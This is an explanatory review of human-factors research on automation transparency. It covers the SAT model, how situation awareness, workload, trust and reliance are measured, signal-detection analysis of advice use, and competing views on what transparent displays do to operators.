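# Automation transparency: the evidence on workload, trust and reliance

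## What automation transparency means and how its effects are measured

Automation transparency means showing the people who work with an automated system what the system is doing, why, what outcome it predicts and how certain that prediction is. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Researchers have applied it mostly where one person oversees equipment that can run largely on its own, such as drones, ships, aircraft and nuclear plants. The operator seldom has time to redo the machine's work and has to decide whether to accept its advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. A transparent display is supposed to help the operator tell good advice from bad.

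The display used in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) illustrates the idea. Students in Australia saw a map with two uncrewed vehicles that could each travel to a search area. Each vehicle was scored on how long it would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would burn, with lower scores being better. Percentages showed how important each score was for the mission, and symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, which changed a vehicle's score if they lay on its path. A decision aid, the Recommender, recommended one vehicle as Plan A. The student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other vehicle, Plan B.

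In the sparse version of the display, the student saw little more than the recommendation and a table whose rows were larger for the more important scores. The fuller version also showed how the aid reached its recommendation. Its table marked which vehicle the aid had rated better and which poorer on each score, and three bar graphs showed the numbers behind those ratings. Symbols above each bar showed any conditions the aid had included and the amount each had added or subtracted.

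Suppose speed carries 80% of the weight in a mission. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 6 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. An aid that misses the rain will recommend vehicle 1. A student with the sparse display has to recalculate the travel times from the map to find the error. On the fuller display, the bar for vehicle 1 shows 20 minutes with no rain symbol above it, while the map shows rain on the path. A student using this display can see the error only by comparing the graph with the map. The student must also judge whether the error matters, because the researchers put harmless errors in a tenth of the correct recommendations to stop students from choosing Plan B at the first sign of a mistake.

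### Seeing into the automation

In technology, "transparent" also has an older meaning that is almost the opposite. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish "seeing through" a system from "seeing into" it. People who steer a distant robot see through the technology when the delay is so short, and the picture so immersive, that they seem to handle the remote objects directly. Designers who want this try to make the machine unnoticeable. A display that lets people see into the automation instead draws attention to what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues remark that "apparent" would be the better word for this. Earlier writers called it visibility or observability, as Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*.

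Even within the "seeing into" sense, definitions differ on whether transparency is a property of the interface or of the operator. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define it as how well the interface lets an operator grasp the automation's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, describes it as the operator's awareness of how the system behaves, how reliable it is and what it is about to do. The US National Academies' phrase, "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", is closer to the second definition. If transparency is understanding, then a display that nobody understands is not transparent, and the claim that transparency improves understanding is true by definition. In practice, experimenters follow the first definition. They change the display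 and then measure the effect on the people using it, so they may find that transparency had no effect.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Most of the vocabulary for describing such displays comes from Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model guided eight of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. "Agent" here means an automated system that can pursue a goal with some independence, and researchers use the word almost interchangeably with "automation".

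The model is structured like the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. Endsley distinguishes perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Bhaskara gives the example of a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft, works out from their position what they are trying to do, and then estimates how likely they are to attack. Chen and colleagues asked what an operator would need to be told about an automated system to reach each kind of awareness of it.

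Level 1 covers the system's present state, its goals and the action it proposes. In the invented mission, these include the recommendation to send vehicle 1 and the priority given to speed. Level 2 covers the reasoning and constraints behind the proposal. Vehicle 1 scored 20 against 24 for its rival, and the calculation did not adjust for weather. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, for instance that vehicle 1 will arrive in 20 minutes with a given amount of fuel left and will probably complete the search. In the actual vehicle display, levels 2 and 3 share the same bar graphs because Tatasciore and colleagues count the projected effect of rain or fog on each vehicle as level 3 information.

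Chen and colleagues originally included uncertainty in level 3, as a property of the predictions. Later experimenters treated it as a separate layer that designers can add to the three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes displays for a small robot that carries a squad's supplies, with level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three plus uncertainty. On the vehicle display, an uncertainty message might read "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which Bhaskara quotes from an earlier experiment. This message concerns one of the inputs. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish such messages from confidence information, which is the automation's estimate of how likely its final recommendation is to be right. For example, uncertainty about the fog may not affect the choice of vehicle if the other one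 is far slower anyway.

Endsley's three kinds of awareness build on each other, but the SAT levels don't have to. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Most experiments have still made the levels cumulative, so a "higher" display includes everything in the lower one plus additional information. When people do better with the higher display, the improvement could come from the kind of information added or from the greater amount.

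Designers also use a good deal of judgement in deciding what belongs at each level. The sparse vehicle display shows how heavily the aid weighs speed, stealth and fuel, which its designers class as level 1 information. In a 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, the weights first appear one level higher, as part of the reasoning. The meaning of "high transparency" varies too. Because the five experiments in the review named their levels differently, Bhaskara sorts their displays under common labels, from low to very high. At the level labelled high, three experiments added predicted outcomes, one added uncertainty and one added the age of the report behind the advice. Two studies that both compare low with high transparency can therefore be testing quite different things.

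Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposes a broader scheme. It covers what a robot should tell people about itself, including its purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses data, and the surrounding conditions that may limit its performance. For example, people who know that a rescue robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over the steering when they learn that the sensors have failed. Unlike the SAT model of 2014, the scheme also covers what the robot conveys about its understanding of the people it works with, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired or overloaded. Some of this information can come from training instead of a screen. Lyons warns against reading too much into experiments in which novices interact with a robot for a few minutes, since a deep understanding of the machine could change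 how people rely on it.

### Measuring awareness and workload

The standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter pauses the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks a few questions, such as where vehicle 2 is, why its route will take longer and which vehicle will reach the search area first. The questions follow Endsley's three steps, and the score is the share answered correctly.

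The questions determine what the score measures. In the supply-robot experiments, they concerned the robot, its reasons and its future state, so an operator could answer them well while knowing little about the terrain or the enemy. If a question asks for a fact that only the fuller display contains, operators who see that display will almost inevitably score higher, but that is weak evidence that they would handle the mission better.

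Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task uses. Researchers most often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance after a period of work. A single overall rating is cruder but quicker to collect. In the vehicle task, students had five seconds after every mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10, which gave Tatasciore and colleagues up to 200 ratings per person.

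Ratings capture only what people notice and are willing to report, so some experimenters measure pupil size, which increases with mental effort. An eye tracker can record it without interrupting the work, but pupils also react to light, which can distort the comparison when two displays differ in brightness. Other experimenters give people a second task and measure how far their performance on it drops. The methods do not always agree, and a finding of "no effect on workload" may be based on only one of them. Van de Merwe and colleagues summarise an earlier review which found that transparency might increase workload, but the evidence was pupil size in a single study.

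### Trust and reliance

According to Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a dominant definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See. In 2004 they described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterised by uncertainty and vulnerability". Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask people about it. One common questionnaire, which appears for instance in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, has 12 items such as "The system is reliable", each with a seven-point scale. The students in the vehicle task answered six items on a five-point scale. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that two trust scales capture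 different constructs, so a rise on one need not mean a rise on the other.

Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether a person follows the automation. For a decision aid, the simplest measure is the percentage of recommendations a person accepts. For a self-driving car, it may be how long the driver leaves the system on. Terms vary a good deal. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) uses "dependence" as the overall term and divides it into compliance, which is agreeing with an alarm, and reliance in a narrow sense, which is agreeing when the system gives no alarm.

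When people give numerical estimates, researchers can use a finer measure, the weight of advice. If A is the person's first estimate, R the machine's recommendation and B the person's revised estimate, the weight of advice is (B − A) / (R − A). Someone who first answers 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. Love and colleagues report that the average in such studies is about 0.3. That average can mislead, because a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever combining the advice with their own estimate.

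The evidence suggests that trust in automation, an attitude, is not interchangeable with use of it, a behaviour, though many researchers write as though it were. Love and colleagues, for example, call the weight of advice a behavioural measure of trust. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use.

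Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants gave an answer, received advice and answered again, while the quality of the advice rose over the session for one group and fell for the other. Participants used the advice more as it improved and less as it worsened, but their trust ratings did not change. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did a simulated multitasking job, and neither their general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system predicted how they used it. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the larger body of work that Patton and Wickens reviewed.

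Trust and reliance can differ because the decision to use an aid also depends on the alternative, which is usually doing the job oneself. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. Someone with moderate trust who doesn't know how to solve the problem alone will rely on the aid, while an expert with the same trust may not. The aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a heavier workload. A display can therefore raise trust scores without changing decisions, or change decisions without affecting trust scores.

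Designers want calibration, a match between how far people trust or rely on a system and how reliable it is, so more trust or reliance is not always better. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that exposes an unreliable system should lower it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment with dermatologists, trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in reliance. Doctors with more trust made better use of correct advice but were worse at resisting wrong advice. A single agreement rate would have hidden this difference, because both tendencies increase agreement.

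### Telling better judgement from more agreement

Researchers separate the two using signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe how people detect faint signals in noise. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues describe these four outcomes and add a fifth, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad recommendation but then chooses another bad plan. This can happen outside the laboratory but not in laboratory tasks with two options, where a participant who rejects a wrong Plan A is left with the correct Plan B.

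Two quantities summarise the pattern. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, which is one minus the correct rejection rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The formulas are based on a model in which each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but the impressions of correct and wrong advice overlap. The operator accepts any recommendation that makes an impression above a cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression of correct advice and that of wrong advice, in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, the operator cannot tell correct advice from wrong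 advice. Bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Negative values mean the operator leans towards agreeing.

In a hypothetical case, an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. With little transparency, a person accepts 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With more transparency, the same person accepts 72 of the correct recommendations and still rejects 10 of the wrong ones.

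| | Little transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 74 (74%) | 82 (82%) |
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong advice accepted, F | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Bias, c | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Accuracy and sensitivity have both gone up, but only because the person no longer rejects eight correct recommendations. The person still accepts ten wrong ones, as before. A summary of the experiment could fairly state that transparency improved the use of the automation. That improvement matters much more in a job where needless rejections waste fuel and time than in one where the display is meant to stop the rare wrong recommendation that gets someone killed.

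Accuracy is also a poor measure when most advice is correct. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would score 80%, better than the person with the sparse display and only just behind the person with the fuller one. For the same reason, accuracy can rise when a person only becomes more willing to agree. If d′ had stayed at 0.84 while the hit rate rose to 0.90, the person would have accepted about 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and accuracy would still have risen from 74% to about 79%.

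The person now accepts 82 recommendations instead of 74, so in one sense they have become more inclined to agree, as the shift in c suggests. But they accept wrong advice exactly as often as before. The value of c changed because it is measured from the midpoint between the impressions that correct and wrong advice make, and that midpoint moved when correct advice began to look better. If sensitivity had risen to 1.28 with c still at −0.42, the person would have improved on both kinds of advice, accepting roughly 68 correct recommendations and rejecting roughly 12 wrong ones. Some leaning towards agreement, and therefore a negative c, is sensible when the aid is right four times in five, unless accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice. The hit rate and the correct rejection rate are therefore worth checking alongside c whenever a study reports them.

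Researchers use effect sizes to compare results across such different scales. A standardised mean difference is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in scores associated with one factor, after subtracting the variation that the other factors account for. Its benchmarks for small, medium and large are 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14.

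## Four views of what transparency does to operators

Researchers broadly agree on what a transparent display should achieve, but they disagree about how it affects operators. Some expect it to restore operators' understanding of the automation with almost no downside. Others expect it to take up their attention. A third group expects it to make operators accept advice more readily, whether or not the advice is right. A fourth doubts that "transparency" refers to a single thing with measurable effects.

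### Transparency costs almost nothing

The psychologist Donald Norman (1990), in *The "problem" of automation*, argued that automation causes trouble because it gives people poor feedback, and that designers were wrong to blame the amount of automation. People who share a job routinely keep each other informed. Norman wrote that the automation of the time was powerful enough to take over people's work but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormality or give that steady feedback.

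Endsley (2017), whose account of situation awareness underlies the SAT model, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy*, in which more capable and reliable automation leaves its operators less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they have to. Better engineering alone cannot solve this problem unless it makes the automation perfect. Endsley's remedy is a system that people can understand and predict. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley adds that the display should show what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Explanations of past decisions are meant to improve people's general understanding of how the system works.

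The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without such a display. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how Boeing installed software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed that the software would never need a pilot's help. It left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training, and nothing in the cockpit showed pilots when it was active. On two flights a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots fought a system they could not understand until the aircraft crashed.

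Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, turns the case for transparency into an argument with five steps:

1. Automation reduces workload and improves performance, or people wouldn't use it.
2. It can fail, either because something breaks or because it behaves in a way its users did not expect.
3. People often respond badly to a failure, partly because they have lost track of the situation.
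4. The more of the work the automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the worse people cope when it fails.
5. Transparency supports situation awareness, so it can reduce the harm that a failure does.

The lumberjack analogy, in which a taller tree falls harder, belongs to the fourth step. A collision-avoidance aid might show the pilot all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. It might suggest climbing or turning left, or simply order a climb. A designer who fears failures could choose a version that does less, but would lose some of the benefit on every ordinary flight. Wickens calls this tradeoff "no free lunch". A transparent display might avoid it, because the automation still does all the work while the operator keeps track of what it is doing. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens counts transparency among the field's great successes, citing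 15 studies, 12 of which found that it made failures less harmful.

Transparency's benefits come without a tradeoff only if workload stays low, because reducing workload is one purpose of automation. Supporters answer that operators of an opaque system already have to work to figure it out. As van de Merwe and colleagues explain the argument, people should find it easier to assess an automated system when information about it is directly available. Students using the sparse vehicle display did this kind of work when they had to recalculate travel times.

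Chen's group adds that people who can see a system's reasoning can contribute what only they know. For example, a planning system might take three constraints into account when the operator has an intelligence report showing that one no longer matters. An operator who cannot see the constraints may never realise that the plan could be better, as the group points out in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

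The argument is weakest between the third step and the fifth. Wickens acknowledges that a meta-analysis of earlier studies found a weak, though statistically significant, link between more automation and less awareness. Wickens also acknowledges that a correlation does not show that lost awareness causes the poor response. Awareness may also fade for reasons that a display cannot fix. People remember what they have done better than what they have watched, so an operator who no longer acts may lose track of even a fully transparent system. Skills also decay with disuse, so a pilot who understands exactly what the autopilot has done wrong may still fly badly by hand.

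### Every display takes attention

Operators can use information on a screen only after they have found it, read it and combined it with what they already know. This takes time and mental capacity, and people can read only one part of a display at once. An operator who supervises automation usually has other visual tasks to do as well.

Suppose an operator supervises six vehicles, each vehicle's planning aid makes one recommendation a minute, and the operator needs four seconds to read the reasons for each recommendation. Reading reasons then takes 24 seconds of every minute, before the operator has compared any of them with the map, answered the radio or looked for threats. Halving the reading time would still leave 12 seconds of reading a minute.

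Whether a transparent display saves effort, as Endsley's supporters claim, depends on what the operator would have done without it. If the operator would have worked out the system's reasons anyway, a display that provides them saves effort. But many operators would simply have accepted the recommendation, and for them the reasons are extra reading. They may make better decisions as a result, but they will take longer to make them. Both sides can therefore be right about different operators, or about the same operator on a quiet day and a busy one.

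Researchers also disagree about when people should receive the information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the dispute. Endsley and others argue that systems that keep learning will change after their operators are trained, so displays must keep people up to date during the work. Christopher Miller argues that people in fast and demanding military operations will be too overloaded to review what an AI system is doing, so he would move transparency to the training and briefing before a mission and the debriefing after it. The National Academies take a middle position, expecting operators to rely on real-time displays when time is short and to use longer explanations when they have time to absorb them. They also mention the criticism that AI explanations are "soliloquies", which give the machine's whole chain of thought to someone who wanted much less.

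Skraaning and colleagues think a display that tried to reveal everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload its operators. They also point out that hiding automation is sometimes right. Electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year by correcting skids automatically. It doesn't explain its reasoning to the driver, who would gain nothing from reading about it during a skid. Boeing made the same choice for MCAS, but pilots turned out to need the information.

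In an experiment by Bond, participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased. But Van de Merwe and colleagues note that the effect on workload may depend on how a display presents information as well as on how much it presents. A symbol next to a vehicle on the map takes less effort to use than a paragraph in a separate window. Wickens, though hopeful that transparency can help operators without adding to their workload, still warns designers to keep such displays simple and avoid distracting the user.

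### A visible rationale persuades

Even an operator with plenty of time may use the information badly. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, examined two ways people fail to check automation. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means using its output instead of looking at the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to attention. People with several tasks turn their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling well. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not prevent it.

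Such behaviour can be sensible, given what a person believes. In a model of visual attention called SEEV, which Wickens uses to explain complacency, four things determine how likely people are to look at a part of a display:

P(look) = S − Ef + Ex + V

S is salience, or how much the area stands out. Ef is the effort of moving the eyes there, which grows with distance. Ex is expectancy, or how likely the person thinks something is to happen there. V is the value of the task the information serves. Expectancy and value together amount to a theory that people look at information in proportion to what they expect to gain from it.

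As automation becomes more reliable, people expect to find less in the raw data behind it, because the data hardly ever reveal a mistake. Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time across all users. Most of them will never have seen it, so their experience gives them no reason to look for it.

A rationale could reduce checking further without making the automation more reliable. Suppose an operator loses 100 points by accepting wrong advice and 5 points' worth of time by checking, and a check always finds the error. An operator who believes the advice is wrong 20% of the time expects a check to save 20 points, so it is worth making. If a convincing explanation lowers the operator's estimate to 2%, the expected saving falls to 2 points and checking no longer seems worthwhile, even though the advice may still be wrong 20% of the time.

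The vehicle display shows how an explanation can look sound when the advice is wrong. When the aid misses the rain, its bar graph still agrees with its recommendation, so a student may see no need to check the map. The graph is also noticeable and close to the recommendation, which in the SEEV model makes people more likely to look at it than at the map.

Explanations can also increase trust for reasons that have little to do with their content. The National Academies draw on a theory by Lee and See, who distinguish three ways trust develops. People may trust something because it makes them feel safe, because it fits a familiar pattern, such as "talking like a pilot", or because they have followed its reasoning. Only the last, which is also the slowest, requires them to examine the argument. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information risked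 making people rely too much on automation.

If this view is right, a transparent display will raise the hit rate and lower the correct rejection rate. Endsley's supporters would expect both rates to rise.

The SEEV model can also support their side, because a designer can make checking easier by putting the raw data next to the recommendation. Wickens includes such displays in the definition of transparency and gives an example from air traffic control, where a view of the aircraft from the side lets controllers see whether a recommended climb would lead into other traffic. Controllers can then judge the advice without relying on someone else's explanation of it. Some disclosures also encourage checking rather than agreement, such as a message that the system is unsure. The persuasion argument therefore applies most strongly to displays that present a confident case for one answer and put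 the evidence elsewhere.

### "Transparency" names no single treatment

Greg Jamieson, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Gyrd Skraaning object to asking what transparency does, arguing that experimenters have changed different things, for different people doing different jobs, and that these differences affect the results. If they are right, a good result with one display is weak evidence that another will work.

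Wickens's own list of what counts as transparency supports the first part of the argument. It includes training in how the automation works and how it might fail, a well-designed picture of its current behaviour, a statement such as "I am 70% confident in this recommendation", an explanation of a particular decision, and the raw data. A course on the limits of a sensor gives an operator a very different kind of help from a percentage on a screen.

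Displays based on the shared SAT model still differ in what they show at each level, and Skraaning and colleagues found such differences even among displays from the laboratory that developed the model. Some displays showed information from one level at another, or showed it twice. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a control group with no transparency, which would test the model better than comparing one level with the next. In 2020 they concluded that the technical basis for transparency was "insufficient to inform design", because designers had applied the leading model inconsistently, tests of it had given inconsistent results, and the alternative models were largely untested. They also advised the nuclear industry to treat the existing findings with caution, since nearly all came from military command and control.

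In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi asked whether reviewers who combine these studies are comparing "apples to bananas". Rajabiyazdi instead sorted experiments by how many types of information they added, how many tasks participants had to do at once and how skilled the participants were. Sorting quickly reduces the number of experiments in each comparison. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance, and one of the resulting comparisons contained only ten. Eight of those ten tested people at the same level of skill, so the comparison can hardly show whether skill matters. Even within a comparison, "one type of information" might mean the automation's status in one study and its reasons in another.

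Transparency can improve performance on average and still make it worse on some displays. For example, the average improvement might be 0.3 standard deviations, while the true effect varies between displays with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the effects followed a bell curve, 95% of displays would have effects between about −0.5 and 1.1, and a company installing a new display would have a roughly 23% chance of making performance worse. Rajabiyazdi therefore considers the effect to expect in a new system as well as the average effect in past ones, and finds little evidence for transparency as a general principle.

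Jamieson and Skraaning accept that transparent displays can help, but they distrust general rules drawn from individual findings. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), they report benefits when displays revealed automation built into individual plant components, but not when the automation took over the execution of procedures. In a reply to David Kaber, a fellow researcher, they say they have learned from 20 years of realistic simulator studies to expect little from general models, and that they prefer to build prototypes and test them in complex work settings.

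This approach is expensive and gives little guidance to a designer who cannot afford a simulator study. It also does not rule out that quite different displays have the same effect. Differences between displays are a good reason to check whether the results differ, but they do not prove that they do. The National Academies accept that the information varies widely between studies but still regard the benefits of transparency as apparent.

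### Where the views conflict

Several of these views can be true together. A display can take attention and still be worthwhile if it saves more work than it creates or prevents a serious mistake. Wickens holds a version of both positions. Only the extreme claims, that transparency never adds to workload and that it always does, contradict each other.

The persuasion argument is compatible with better awareness of the automation, but it contradicts the further claim that greater awareness leads to better decisions about the automation. An operator may be able to report exactly what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts, and still accept its wrong advice, because an operator can know the system's reasons without knowing whether they are good.

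It also complicates the evidence on workload. People who read an explanation instead of checking the raw data may have the same workload as before, or even less. A finding of "no added workload" would therefore fit both a display that helps people without adding work and one that leads them to stop checking. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to know how often people rejected wrong advice.

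Jamieson, Rajabiyazdi and Skraaning can accept any of the other three views as a description of a particular display, but they deny that any of them holds for transparency in general. They therefore disagree with the other views partly over whether transparency has an average effect that would help predict the results of a new display. Consistent results across a large pool of studies would be evidence against their position.

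A second question is how much workload awareness adds, particularly for professionals with several things to do at once. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, for example, compared transparent and opaque displays with 24 Army aviators. The views also differ on whether people become more selective in accepting advice or only accept more of it. Experimenters can test this by giving them wrong advice as well as right. Similarly, Chen's group expects trust to follow the system's reliability, while the persuasion argument implies that a good explanation can raise trust in a bad system. If the effects depend on the display, researchers need to find out which information matters: the system's reasons, its predictions, its confidence or the raw data.

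## What the reviews and meta-analyses find on average

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers published at least six reviews or meta-analyses of the experiments on transparency. The early reviews covered five experiments each, and the largest meta-analysis covered 81 studies. Most of the reviewers concluded that transparent displays help operators, usually without adding to their workload, but Rajabiyazdi found no reliable average benefit. The reviewers chose different experiments and combined the results differently, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

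### The early reviews

Bhaskara's 2017 report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group compared five experiments, most of them from Chen's group. Operators generally performed better when the display gave the automation's reasons. Adding more information did not always help, and in two experiments by Wright and colleagues it made performance worse. Only one of the five experiments measured situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasons and predicted outcomes but not when it also showed uncertainty.

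Bhaskara suggested that too much information may overwhelm operators. Their workload ratings stayed the same, so if they were overwhelmed, they apparently did not feel it. The extra information could also have distracted them or given them reasons to doubt good advice. Bhaskara called for research into the mechanism.

In 2020 Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft again reviewed five experiments. They saw emerging evidence that transparency makes people's use of automation more accurate, but the single pupil-size result hinted at extra workload. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this review that a display showing only an outline of the plan does not generally improve performance. The benefit seems to begin when the display explains the plan.

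Van de Merwe and colleagues describe another review, which covered five experiments, including two that Bhaskara and colleagues had also covered. The reviewers found the tests of the leading models as inconclusive as Skraaning and colleagues did. With only five experiments, it is hard to tell whether inconsistent results come from the displays, the tasks or chance.

### Counting improvements and declines

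Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, looking in three databases for peer-reviewed experiments from 2000 to January 2021. They found 1,714 records, including 139 duplicates. They kept 59 articles after reading titles and abstracts, and 17 after reading the full texts. Each of the 17 compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and measured awareness, workload or performance. Nine were military, two each covered cars, civil defence and civil aviation, and one each covered nuclear power and robotics. The oldest dates from 2014, the year Chen and colleagues published the SAT model.

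The following counts are based on the text of the review. A study with several experiments or measures counts as showing an improvement if at least one of them did.

| | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (nine studies) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Mental workload | 4 (lower) | The other studies that reported it | 2 (higher) |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Speed of response to proposals | 2 | 1 | 1 |

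The evidence that transparency improves awareness is weaker than the count suggests, with five studies reporting improvements and none reporting declines. Only two of the five found a clear overall improvement, and both came from one group's work on supervising drones. A third found gains in understanding and prediction but did not report an overall score. In a study of a helicopter crew working with drones, awareness improved on SAGAT but not on a self-rating questionnaire. In the nuclear study, awareness improved in one of three experiments. Better awareness also does not guarantee better task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

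Neither of the two increases in workload is strong evidence of overload. In one study, people looked at the display for longer at a time, as expected when it contains more symbols. In the other, people supervising a robot in a maze gave higher ratings mainly for physical demand. The researchers thought participants might have experienced the extra reading as physical effort.

The four reductions in workload came from the two drone studies, two of the three nuclear experiments and a study in which an automated wingman told the pilot how it intended to help. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled studies of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change, and found that it reliably reduces workload. Transparency did not reduce workload as consistently, though it seldom produced a measurable increase.

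Performance is harder to summarise, because experimenters used different measures, from reaction times to the number of objects found in a search. Jamieson and Skraaning found that revealing the automation in individual plant components helped operators respond faster and detect problems better. But when separate screens showed what the plant-wide automation was doing, operators detected fewer problems and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching the process and the automation at once may have exceeded the operators' capacity, and that the separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

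The results also depended on the task. In six studies, participants judged proposals from the automation. Three of these found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and none found a change in workload. Only one of the six measured awareness. In another of the six, airline pilots checked recommended diversions less often when the display was more transparent. They may have understood the recommendations more quickly or become complacent.

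In five studies, participants supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, and most of these studies found better performance with little or no extra workload. In the other six, participants only watched, and the results were mixed. Only one of those six measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them.

Only five of the 17 studies measured all three outcomes needed to test whether transparency improves awareness and performance without increasing workload. Three found broadly favourable results, though one of these, the nuclear study, also included the experiment in which operators did worse. A fourth found higher workload and no gain, and the fifth found no effects. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or members of the public, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

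### Why a count can mislead

Statisticians call this method vote counting, because each study counts as one vote for a benefit, a harm or no effect. A vote for "no effect" usually means only that the difference was not statistically significant, which depends on the number of participants as well as on the display.

Suppose a display improves performance by half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and researchers compare it with an older display using two groups of 20 people. They would get a significant result only about a third of the time. If 15 teams ran the same experiment, about five would report a benefit and ten no effect. A reader who counted the studies on each side would conclude that the display usually fails, even though it worked equally well in all 15 laboratories.

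Small studies can miss increases in workload in the same way. An experiment of this size would detect an increase of 0.4 standard deviations less than a quarter of the time, so a long list of studies that found "no difference in workload" cannot rule out a moderate increase. The four significant reductions are better evidence against an increase, since a display that generally added to workload would rarely produce them by chance. Experiments that test each person on every display can detect smaller effects, but a sample of ten is still small.

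Researchers can sometimes overcome the problem by combining similar experiments. When the Australian vehicle-display researchers did this, they found an improvement in accuracy that their latest experiment alone had not shown.

### The largest meta-analysis

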